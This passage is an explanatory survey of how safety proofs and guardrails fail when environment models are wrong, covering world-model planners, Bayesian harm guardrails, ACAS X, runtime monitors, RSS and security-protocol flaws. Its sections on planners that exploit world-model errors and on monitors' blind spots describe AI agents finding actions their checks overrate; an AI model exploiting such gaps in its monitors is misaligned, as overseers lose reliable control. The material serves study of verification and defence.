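Neither approach produces a perfect model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for what a proof is worth when the model is slightly wrong. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a policy is safe in the model for n steps. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is 0.001, the model is right 99.9% of the time. But over 1,000 steps, the proof guarantees only a 0.999^1,000, or 37%, probability of staying safe. The real probability may be much higher, since many errors are harmless. For example, the model of the crossing excluded the 55 m/s train, but the gates could still handle it.

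A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000. To establish this by testing, engineers would need about 367,000 steps in a row without an error, at the confidence used above for unseen events. Those steps would also have to resemble the ones the system will take in use.

### Agents that find the model's errors

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot may identify a rarely used shortcut as the best route. Its world model predicts the shortcut is safe because the training data include no forklifts there, but forklifts do use it.

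Suppose the robot spent one step in every 1,000 of its training in the shortcut, and the model is wrong there and right everywhere else. The measured ε is 0.001. Once the robot prefers the shortcut, it goes that way on every trip, and the model is wrong each time. The bound (1 − ε)^n is still mathematically valid, but the measured ε no longer applies. Delgrange notes that current estimates of a model's error tend to assume either that the data keep the same distribution or that the agent has already explored every state.

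The change in behaviour is a systematic effect of search. A program that searches for the action with the best predicted outcome will find both actions that really are good and actions that the model overrates. The longer it searches, the more overrated actions it can find.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in learned world models that predict how a scene will look after a series of actions. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door into another room. In each round, the planner tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, and looks for similar sequences in the next round. It normally returns one plan after 30 rounds, but Tian and colleagues also executed the plan it had after every round.

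The predicted results kept improving, but the plans actually solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60. The planner's final plans failed on 64 (52%) of the 122 problems that it had solved in at least one round. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%, so this kind of exploitation is common but not inevitable.

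Tian and colleagues traced the failures on the Wall task to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both rates, yet its validation error was normal. The planner exploited the contradiction by choosing actions that were too large. After they retrained the model on corrected positions, the planner later lost only 5% of the problems it had solved, down from 52%, and its success rate rose to 82%. Retraining on the original positions made little difference, so the correction caused the improvement. These were navigation tasks, but a gatekeeper that relied on the same model would have approved the failed plans, because the model predicted that they would reach the goal.

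Restricting the planner to familiar actions doesn't solve the problem. Limiting every action to the range in the training data reduced the loss on the Wall task to 37%. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the loss stayed at 16%, because the planner combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. None of the warning scores that Tian and colleagues tried reliably separated failing plans from successful ones. Their remedy is a small network that infers the actions between predicted states, so that the planner can avoid plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This raised success on the Wall task from 39% to 76%, but the planner still lost 10% of the problems it had solved.

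*Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of exploitation in a different task, swinging up a two-link pendulum. Actual returns were close to predicted returns, probably because the agent planned only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. Replanning also helped on the Wall task. The ordinary planner succeeded 88% of the time there when it could make a second plan and each search stopped after ten rounds. But replanning can't undo harm that has already happened, such as a delivery robot's collision with a forklift.

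*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains why a more accurate model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the wrong order, so that an agent guided by the model would prefer the worse one. It proves that in any sufficiently rich set of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or treats them all as equal. This is also true among policies close to the best.

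Many of these wrong rankings involve tiny differences, so the paper also asks how far ahead an agent can plan before they become large. Let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities over all states and actions, and let g be the largest misranking that the designer will tolerate. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the safe planning horizon is

H = ½ [1 + g + √((1 − g)² + 4g/δ)].

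If δ = 0.001 and the designer tolerates a misranking worth one step's full reward (g = 1), H is about 33 steps. This guarantee is about ranking policies, so it isn't directly comparable with the 37% above. An important advantage is that δ is the worst error anywhere, so a search can't find a larger one. But δ is much harder to measure than an average error, because the engineers need good data on every action in every state.

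The interval models meet the same need. If the robot has rarely used the shortcut, the intervals there are wide, and the worst case includes a collision. If every interval contains the true value, the agent can't find a policy whose real risk is higher than its worst-case risk in the model, however long it searches. But the agent can still exploit a false p_min or a missing transition.

Large neural networks have too many possible states for engineers to sample them all. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) proposes that agents use a learned model only where its uncertainty is low. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and see where they disagree. Tian and colleagues tried a version of this with five models on the Wall task. It succeeded 61% of the time, better than the ordinary planner but worse than their own check. This method can miss errors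 because models trained on the same wrong positions can all make the same mistake.

### Acting on the most pessimistic plausible theory

A Bayesian approach keeps many complete theories of the world and weights each one by how plausible it is given the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use this approach to decide when to block an agent's action in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They imagine a committee in which each member has a different theory, all the theories fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. If the members vote and the right one is in the minority, the committee may approve a harmful action. If the committee instead uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate.

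When some theories are more plausible than others, the method picks the theory for which

(weight of the theory) × (probability of harm according to the theory)

is largest, and uses that theory's probability of harm. Suppose theory A has a weight of 98% and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while theory B has a weight of 2% and gives it a 50% chance. The weighted average is 1.1%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would approve the action. The products are 0.00098 for A and 0.01 for B, so the cautious rule uses B's estimate of 50% and blocks the action. If further data reduce B's weight below about 0.2%, the rule switches to A and approves it.

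If the samples are independent and the true theory is on the list, the true theory eventually has the largest weight. The cautious theory's weight times its probability of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. Once the true theory has the largest weight, the cautious theory's probability of harm must therefore be at least as high as the true theory's, so the estimate is a valid upper bound on the true risk.

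The theorem doesn't specify how many samples are needed to reach this point, so it can't be used to check whether a guardrail has passed it. An acting agent also influences what it observes, so its samples aren't independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove bounds that hold only with a certain probability, and raising that probability generally makes the bounds looser. Calculating the weights exactly also usually takes too much computation, so a real system would have to approximate them.

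The most demanding condition is that the true theory is on the list and starts with a weight above zero. If it is missing, more data will shift weight towards the theories that come closest to predicting the observations, which may still be wrong about a harm that has never appeared in the data. In the warehouse, if no theory allows for forklifts in the shortcut, even the most pessimistic one will predict that the route is safe. Listing theories raises the same problem as listing behaviours, although a theory can include events that nobody has observed.

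Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a guardrail based on a related idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train an AI system to estimate Bayesian probabilities for statements about the world, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. The guardrail would withhold an output if its predicted risk exceeded the risk of staying silent by more than a set margin. The predicted risk is a weighted average over explanations rather than the estimate from the most pessimistic explanation, so a theory like B would count only in proportion to its weight.

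Their theorem shows that, under assumptions about the training process, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm in a coordinated way. This is a different danger from a missing theory. They define safety relative to the Bayesian probabilities, not the true ones, and their proof doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian probabilities can be wrong if the data are insufficient, the initial weights are bad, or the set of possible models doesn't fit the world.

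## What does each error do to a verified vehicle or aircraft controller?

The hospital robot's model could list its corridors and count the accidents in each. An aircraft moves continuously through too many positions and speeds to list, so engineers describe its motion with differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. A *hybrid system* combines such equations with a program that makes decisions at intervals. These models represent the environment mainly with numbers, such as how hard a vehicle can brake, how long a pilot takes to react and how sharply another aircraft can climb.

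### Proving that motion stays within bounds

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) explains the method with a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds m litres, and its pipes carry at most 1 litre per second in or out. The controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds and then chooses a net flow f of at most (m − x)/ε. Until the next measurement, the level follows x′ = f. For example, if m is 100, ε is 10 and the level is 95, the controller may add up to 0.5 litres per second.

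The proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every round of deciding and moving preserves. Here the invariant is that the level lies between 0 and m. In one round the level rises by at most ε × (m − x)/ε, which is the space left in the tank. By induction, the tank never overflows. The proof also covers the moments between measurements.

The model assumes that the water flows exactly as commanded and that the controller is never late. If the controller acts 2 s late in the example, the level reaches 101 litres. Engineers can allow for errors in the flow by adding a disturbance to the equation. If up to 0.1 litres per second more than commanded may flow in, the controller must command at most 0.4 litres per second when the level is 95 litres. If they allow for an extra 1 litre per second, the controller can't deliberately fill the tank past 90 litres, even if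 the valves work perfectly.

### ACAS X and the intruder that flies straight

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace the collision-avoidance system that airliners already carried. It advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed so that they avoid near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

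ACAS X chooses its advice from a lookup table with more than 29 million regions, too many to verify directly as a hybrid system. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead derived a *safe region* for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory in any permitted way avoids a near collision. They proved the regions correct in KeYmaera X and then compared them with the table. Their environment model was independent of the one the designers used to compute the table, so the comparison could expose errors that a check against the designers' own model would miss.

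The proof is about the advice, so the pilot belongs to the environment along with the other aircraft, called the intruder.

| Part of the environment | Assumption | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Flies straight, with constant horizontal and vertical speed | Underinclusive if it manoeuvres |
| Pilot's delay | Responds within a set time and may accelerate up or down until then, up to a limit | Underinclusive if the pilot is slower, overinclusive if the limit is far above what pilots do |
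| Pilot's response | Accelerates towards the advised vertical speed at g/4 or more, or g/3 for stronger advisories | Underinclusive if the pilot responds weakly or not at all |
| Sensors | Report exact positions and speeds | Underinclusive if readings contain errors |

Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, closing at 1,000 ft/s, and ACAS X tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. If the pilot responds immediately from level flight with acceleration a, the height gained after t seconds, once the aircraft has reached the advised speed, is

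25t − 25²/(2a).

With a equal to g/4, the aircraft needs about 5.6 s to gain 100 ft, so the advisory must come while the intruder is at least 6,100 ft away. If the pilot flies level for 5 s before responding, the minimum distance grows to 11,100 ft. But if the model also lets the pilot accelerate downwards at g/2 during those 5 s, the aircraft can be 200 ft lower and descending at 4,800 ft/min when the pilot starts to respond. On its own, this advisory would then have to come when the intruder is about 45,000 ft away, beyond the 7 nautical miles (42,500 ft) that Jeannin and colleagues give as the upper end of a typical encounter.

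### What the ACAS X tables advised

Jeannin and colleagues checked a development version of the tables, version 13. The tables store scores for 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice, and the check took about eight days on a computer cluster. They counted an advisory as a counterexample if it did not meet the proved condition but another available advisory did.

Jeannin and colleagues first required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. About 15 billion of the 196 billion states in this test failed. Many of these failures were harmless, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. The team therefore also looked for advisories that no later advisory could correct, and found between 32 million and 899 million such advisories among all 648 billion states, depending on the assumptions about the pilot.

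Both ends of that range come from tests where the pilot starts to follow the first advisory after 5 s and a second one after 7 s. In the tests that gave the lower number, the pilot hardly accelerates before responding and then follows the advisory with exactly the minimum acceleration. In those that gave the higher number, the pilot can accelerate at up to g/2 before responding and at up to g/4 more than the minimum afterwards. Jeannin and colleagues note that g/2 during the delay may be unrealistic. The proved conditions are also stricter than necessary in some geometries, so a counterexample is a reason to examine an encounter but doesn't prove that the aircraft would collide.

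One such encounter exposed a real fault. An aircraft was climbing at 1,980 ft/min towards an intruder that was 600 ft higher and descending at 1,500 ft/min, with 20 s until their closest approach. If both had continued, the climbing aircraft would have passed 560 ft above the intruder. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who levelled off at g/4 and received no further advice would have passed about 30 ft below the intruder. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour by simulation and was correcting it in a later version.

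In another encounter, both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 ft above and descending faster. The table's advisory was to maintain the descent. Given the assumed delays, no later advisory could prevent a near collision, because the strongest descent available was only 2,500 ft/min. An initial advisory to climb would have solved the problem.

The comparison covered only the points stored in the table, not the values ACAS X calculates between them. Also, an advisory that passed was safe only if the intruder flew straight.

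### An intruder that can manoeuvre

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) calls the straight-flight assumption rigid and replaces it with a game between two pilots. One pilot receives an advisory and chooses an acceleration, and then the intruding aircraft's pilot chooses one. Some of the paper's models let the intruder change its vertical speed, and another lets it make limited horizontal turns.

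The intruder's acceleration still needs a limit. If the intruder can outmanoeuvre the aircraft that ACAS X protects, no strategy can guarantee an escape, so the specification is unrealizable. Cleaveland and colleagues consider a limit reasonable because every type of aircraft has physical limits on how fast it can change its vertical speed.

The game also changes what the theorem guarantees. Jeannin and colleagues proved that every permitted way of following a safe advisory avoids a near collision, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues proved that the pilot always has *some* manoeuvre that avoids one. Their model covers more intruders, but a pilot who obeys the advisory may still have to choose the right acceleration.

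Proofs of this kind are getting easier to produce. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that automatically generates an explicit description of the safe region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to transfer the ACAS X safety theorem from one description of the region to an equivalent one. These methods reduce the work of proving safety but leave the proof's assumptions about pilots and intruders unchanged.

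### Neural networks that passed their own checks

ACAS Xu is a version for unmanned aircraft that advises turns. Researchers proposed replacing its table with 45 neural networks that together would be 1,000 times smaller. The networks became a popular test for verification tools, but most studies checked only single decisions, such as whether a network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Whether the turn prevents a collision depends on how the aircraft moves and what the networks command next.

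*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. Its program starts from all possible near collisions and works backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks' commands would lead to a near collision. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are still outside the system's range of 60,760 ft, it has found an encounter that the system fails to resolve. To keep the search finite, the program rounds positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. Bak and Tran then replay each failure without rounding.

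The model assumes perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A safety proof under these assumptions would cover few real flights, but a collision under them is strong evidence of a fault, because a real encounter can come close to these conditions. An underinclusive model can therefore be good for finding faults, for the same reason that engineers use must arrows to prove that some behaviour exists.

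The program usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's bearing passed from −180° to 180°, which is the same direction but a very different input to the network.

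Random simulation was much less effective than the backward search. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it found an average of 17 failures when both aircraft started at the same height and 0.07 when they started at different heights. Even 150 million simulations at the same height found no failure in which the protected aircraft flew faster than 452 ft/s, while the backward search found one at 882 ft/s.

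Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the protected aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. But 1,000 ft/s is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, and the original networks failed again at 964 ft/s. These were early prototype networks, and Jeannin and colleagues examined a development version, so neither study found failures in equipment in service.

### A monitor derived from the model

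An aircraft could check during flight whether the intruder is flying straight. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method generates such checks from a verified model. Its *model monitor* checks whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the current one. Solving differential equations during operation could take too long, so a theorem prover reduces the check to arithmetic in advance and proves that the arithmetic is correct.

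For the water tank, the monitor checks that the flow was within its limits, that no more than ε seconds have passed, and that neither the old nor the new water level was negative. It also checks that the new level equals the old level plus the flow multiplied by the elapsed time. This last check needs some tolerance because real water never follows the equation exactly.

ModelPlex also produces a *controller monitor*, which checks each command before it takes effect and replaces any that the verified controller could not have issued. As in Simplex, the main controller can therefore be unverified. As long as the monitors' checks pass, the safety proof applies to the current run of the real system, but this doesn't show that it will apply to future runs.

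An alarm from the model monitor can come too late. Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 95 litres and the controller commands an inflow of 0.5 litres per second, but the valve sticks and lets in 1 litre per second. The tank is full after 5 s, while the next measurement may not come until 10 s. The monitor then correctly detects the fault, but water has already been spilling for 5 s.

A *prediction monitor* addresses this by checking in advance whether a command would stay safe if the system deviated from the model by a limited amount. If the limit is 0.1 litres per second, the monitor permits a flow of at most 0.4 litres per second at this level, but a stuck valve that lets in 1 litre per second still floods the floor. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover the stuck valve, and the controller could then fill the tank only to about 90 litres. Mitsch and Platzer state that no safety guarantee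 is possible if the real system may differ from the model without limit.

Monitors also can't detect what happens between measurements. An aircraft could dip and recover between two measurements that both fit the model. Here too, the guarantee depends on a limit on how far the real motion can deviate from the model. Without that limit, ModelPlex can detect a mismatch only at the next measurement and then start the fallback controller as early as possible. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* extends ModelPlex to systems that can't measure every quantity exactly.

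Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) combine monitors of this kind with verified compilation in *VeriPhy*, so that the proof also covers the program the machine runs. They tested the system on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment fits the model.

### Choosing a margin for error

Recent work on *safety filters*, which adjust unsafe commands as little as possible, tries to handle this mismatch directly. Many filters use a function h that is zero or positive when the system is safe. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) studies filters that allow a command only if

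predicted next h − c ≥ (1 − γ) × current h,

where γ limits how fast h may fall and c is a margin for errors in the model. If the true next value is never more than c below the prediction, the real system also satisfies the original condition without the margin.

Suppose h is now 10 and γ is 0.2, so the predicted next value must be at least 8 + c. If the best available command has a predicted value of 9, a margin c of 1 still permits it, but a margin of 1.5 rules out every command. If there is no margin and the model overestimates h by 1.5, the filter may accept a command with a predicted value of 8 whose true value is 6.5. Repeated errors of this size can make the system unsafe. The paper certifies the margin using e-values, a measure of statistical evidence that remains valid however often someone checks it during operation.

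A system that adapts while it runs needs a margin that accounts for the adaptation. In *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026), the filter keeps a known reference model safe while an adaptive controller makes the real system follow it. The real system can lag behind the reference during adaptation, so the filter's margin must cover both this tracking error and the remaining error in the model's parameters.

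*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) gives a learning agent several models, each with a verified controller and its own monitors. The agent takes only actions that every remaining model permits, and it discards a model when an observation contradicts it. One version of the algorithm favours actions that help rule out models, so that wrong models don't keep restricting the agent.

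The car approaching a wall at 20 m/s could use this method with one model for dry roads and one for wet roads. Once a brake test had ruled out the wet road, it could wait longer before braking. But neither model covers ice, where the car can brake at only 2 m/s² and would need 100 m to stop. The safety guarantee requires the set to include an accurate model, much as Bengio and colleagues require the true theory to be on their list. Adding models makes this more likely, but the agent also needs at least one action that is permitted under all of them.

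### Robots that freeze in a crowd

Robots moving through crowds often run out of permitted actions. Suppose a cafeteria holds one person for every two square metres, and each can walk at 1.4 m/s in any direction. Neighbours are then about 1.4 m apart. Within one second, the places somebody might reach cover the whole floor, so a robot that may enter only places nobody can reach has to stand still.

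Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes one cause as overly conservative predictions that together block every path. These predictions are overinclusive, and the obvious remedy is to predict each person's path more precisely.

But *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that precise predictions are not enough. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, even a perfect forecast of their intended paths contains no gap for the robot. Real people make room as the robot approaches, just as they do for each other. A model in which they walk straight on whatever the robot does is overinclusive, because it allows collisions that people would avoid, and underinclusive, because it leaves out their stepping aside. Here the omission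 makes the robot *more* cautious, because the missing behaviour would have helped it.

Trautman therefore built a statistical model that predicts the robot's path and people's paths together, on the assumption that the robot and people will avoid one another. He compared it with other planners in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities close to one person per square metre, the best version performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run without a model of cooperation, the robot hit a wall while trying to avoid people who would have let it through.

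Freezing can be dangerous as well as inconvenient, because planners sometimes choose extreme detours instead of stopping. But Trautman's results are experimental and don't prove safety. A planner that assumes people will step aside also depends on them noticing the robot, and someone looking at a phone may not notice it.

### What drivers can reasonably foresee

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and its formula for following distances. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as a set of mathematical rules intended to guarantee, as a theorem, that a car that obeys them avoids collisions. The guarantee depends on assumptions about other road users.

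RSS limits the model to behaviour that a driver could reasonably foresee. Koopman and colleagues calculated that, with two cars at 25 m/s, the rear car needed a gap of 40.5 m if the front car could brake at up to 1 g. If the front car could stop instantly, the same formula would require about 72 m. If a car in the next lane might swerve at any moment, often no gap on an ordinary road would be enough, so a self-driving car that allowed for every physically possible movement would be stuck, like the robot in the cafeteria.

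*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) explains that RSS separates acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving, and that there would be no accidents if every car followed its rules. The paper describes this distinction as social because it depends on what a society accepts. A model that includes all normal driving in one city could therefore leave out normal driving in another. The model also leaves out some drivers who break the rules, however carefully the self-driving car follows them. Standards for automated driving now list the kinds of assumptions developers should consider.

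*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in KeYmaera X and proves that a car following the rules doesn't hit the car ahead. The proof covers motion along the road but not sideways. The method also turns the model into Python code and uses monitors to measure how well the model agrees with a driving simulation. Engineers can use any disagreement to correct the model, but they still need observations of traffic to check whether real drivers stay within the chosen bounds.

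### The wheels at Warsaw

An environment model can also be wrong about what a sensor reading means. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway and ran off the end. Two of the 70 people on board died. The logic controlling the aircraft's braking systems depended on a model of what it means to be on the ground, although no formal proof was involved.

According to an engineering analysis published by the University of Bielefeld, this logic released reverse thrust and the lift dumpers (panels that press the aircraft onto its wheels) only when both main wheels were on the ground, or when one was on the ground and turning at a speed equivalent to at least 72 knots. Such a condition prevents the systems from deploying in flight, where they could be disastrous.

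The crew landed with one wing low, a normal technique in a crosswind. According to the accident report, the right main wheel touched down 770 m along the runway and the left one 9 s later, at 1,525 m. Water up to 3 mm deep covered the runway, and a tyre sliding on water may not spin up. For those 9 s, the aircraft was on the ground but met neither condition, and it travelled 755 m without reverse thrust or lift dumpers.

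The wheel brakes also depended on the wheels turning. The pilot tried them after the first contact and asked the other pilot to help when they failed to work. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* reports that the brakes began to work only about 4 s after the left wheel touched down.

The logic did what its designers had specified. If engineers had assumed that an aircraft on the ground always meets one of the two conditions, they could have proved that reverse thrust is available whenever the aircraft is on the ground. The proof would have been valid, but the model would have left out a landing in which the aircraft touches down on one wheel and that wheel slides on water.

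## In which systems did the proof hold and the deployment fail?

Some systems have failed despite a published proof about them. In most of these cases the proof is still valid, and the fault lies in the environment model, the specification, code outside the proof or, occasionally, the tools that check the proof. The Airbus that ran off the runway in Warsaw is not one of these cases, because nobody had proved anything about its braking logic.

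### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs one service on several computers so that the service keeps running when some of them crash. The protocols that keep the computers in agreement are hard to program, which makes them attractive targets for verification. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Two of them, IronFleet and Verdi, keep copies of a service synchronized so that they appear to users as a single server. The third, Chapar, stores data and guarantees *causal consistency*, meaning that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause.

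The team read the code, tested it on a network and a file system that misbehaved in permitted ways, and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although the team spent more than eight months looking. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools.

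One of the shim bugs involves duplicated packets. Chapar's servers send each other updates by UDP, an internet protocol that may deliver a packet twice. Suppose one user sets an entry to "NA" and then changes it to "Request". A second user reads the request and stores "Reply" in another entry. Then the network delivers the "NA" update again. The receiving server checks only whether all the updates that this one depends on have arrived. They have, so the server resets the first entry to "NA". A third user can now read the reply but not the request that caused it.

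The algorithm behind Chapar assumes a reliable network. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds as long as the network behaves as their model describes, and they are right about the theorem. But the model includes too little, because it leaves out behavior that UDP allows by design. The developers suggested remedies such as adding reordered packets to the model or no longer using UDP. A shim that discarded duplicate packets would have made the assumption true. The same bug can therefore count as an omission in the model or a defect in unverified code, depending on which the engineers decide to fix.

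Other shim bugs came from false assumptions about ordinary computers. Verdi's shim worked correctly only if a single network read returned a whole request and every disk write was complete, even when the server crashed partway through. If a crash left a log entry half written, the server crashed again at every restart. Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang, which replicated systems are supposed to prevent.

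One crash happened in code generated from the verified program itself. When a server falls behind, another server lists the log entries the first one has missed, using a function that calls itself once per entry. With more than 500,000 missing entries, this function ran out of stack memory, which the model treated as unlimited. Verdi's theorem is that the servers never give wrong answers, so a crash doesn't contradict it.

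The two specification bugs caused no wrong results, but they would have let a faulty program pass verification. A client that gets no answer resends its request, and the server should carry out the request only once. IronFleet's server did this, but the specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew about the gap and don't consider it a bug, because they define the guarantee differently. The other bug was in an example program for Chapar, where an assertion repeated the condition that the program had just tested, so it was always true, like a proof about an empty model.

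The verification tools also had bugs. If the theorem prover crashed, IronFleet's build program reported that verification had succeeded, even for a program that asserted a falsehood. The package also included incompatible library files that made the prover crash. Both faults were outside the part of the verifier that does the reasoning, in the code that starts that part and reads its output.

### A deadlock on the way to an asteroid

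NASA had an early failure of this kind in space. Remote Agent was an AI program that planned and carried out the activities of the Deep Space 1 probe during an experiment in May 1999. Two years earlier, Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA had modelled part of its executive, the component that carries out plans, and found five errors by checking the model with an automatic tool called SPIN.

During the flight, Remote Agent deadlocked, meaning its processes waited for one another forever. One process had checked a condition and then gone to sleep until it changed. If the change comes between the check and the sleep, the process misses it and never wakes up. The earlier analysis had found the same kind of error in a different part of the program, but nobody had checked the part that failed. Controllers had to interrupt the experiment, and Remote Agent met its objectives in a later run.

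The fault was in unverified code, and the earlier results were correct for the part they covered. Still, the engineers knew what the error looked like and could have searched the rest of the program for it.

### Hardware that does more than its model

A proof about an operating system relies on a model of the processor. In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, a team that included Murray completed a proof that the seL4 kernel prevents unwanted information flow between partitions of a computer. According to Murray and van Oorschot, the team warned in its paper that the proof might still hold despite an obvious channel between partitions. This could happen if somebody moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forgot to clear them when switching between partitions.

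Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons discovered such a channel on the ARMv6 processor, the same platform for which the team had verified seL4. The processor keeps a small record called the exclusive monitor state, which helps programs share memory. The kernel never used this record, so the model didn't include it and the kernel didn't clear it. A program in one partition could conceivably use it to signal to a program in another.

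The theorem remained true, but its model of the hardware was underinclusive. The team had described the right type of omission in advance and still missed an example on its own platform. (It then began a proof about a fuller processor model to look for other forgotten state.)

Speculative execution affected many more systems. Suppose a program reads element i of an array only if i is smaller than the array's length. Using a sensible model of this program, an engineer could prove that it changes only the parts of the cache, the processor's fast temporary memory, that can hold the program's own variables. But modern processors guess the result of the test and begin reading before the test finishes. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the value but leaves traces in the cache, from which an attacker may learn secrets. Researchers published this as the Spectre attack in January 2018.

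Adding speculative execution to the model repairs that particular proof, but Murray and van Oorschot warn that modellers may have to add another exotic processor feature the following year. Row-hammer had already disproved the assumption that a memory cell changes only when it is written to. An omission in a standard processor model weakens every proof that uses the model, whereas duplicated packets were a problem only for Chapar.

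Operators can also break an assumption that the verifiers did write down. The seL4 information-flow theorem applies only if device interrupts are disabled, because the kernel doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Many users can't accept that restriction. Murray and van Oorschot report that nobody had proved a weaker theorem, covering only memory isolation, for systems with interrupts enabled.

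### Adversaries who search for the omission

Networks sometimes duplicate packets by accident, rarely at the worst moment, but an attacker can choose when to duplicate one. If an attacker can cause a behaviour that a security protocol's environment model omits, it therefore matters little how often that behaviour occurs naturally.

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. Researchers proved in 2005 that this key stays secret. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) reports that nobody had found an attack on the exchange in more than a decade. The encryption that uses the key had its own security proof. This encryption combines each packet with a counter value and is secure only if no value repeats under the same key.

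Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could make devices reset the counter. The access point resends the third of the four messages if it seems lost, and many devices then reinstalled the same key and reset the counter. The attacker could then decrypt some of the traffic. Most of the devices the two researchers examined were vulnerable.

Both theorems still hold, since the attacker never learns the key, but nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure together. The handshake proof didn't limit how often a device may install the key, so its specification was too weak for the encryption. The handshake is part of the encryption's environment, and it did something that the encryption's model excluded. In Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), Matthew Green calls the vulnerability straightforward and asks how it survived for so many years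 in a protocol with a formal proof.

SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote computer, had a similar gap. In 2002, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre proved that several versions of its encryption were secure. In their model, the receiver gets each encrypted message whole, but a real network delivers a stream of bytes in fragments of any size, and the receiver has to decrypt the beginning of a message to find out how long it is. In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson showed that an attacker who controls the fragments can use the receiver's reactions to recover up to 32 bits of the hidden text at a time, with a low probability of success. Later proofs included partial messages, which the 2002 environment model had left out.

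Researchers formally analysed TLS 1.3, which protects much of the web's traffic, while its designers were still working on it. Two machines that already share a secret key can use it to authenticate each other. If only those two know the key, each can conclude that a valid message comes from the other. *Selfie* (Drucker and Gueron, 2019) showed that this conclusion can be false when a machine acts as both client and server. An attacker can send the machine's own messages back to it, and the machine then accepts itself as its partner.

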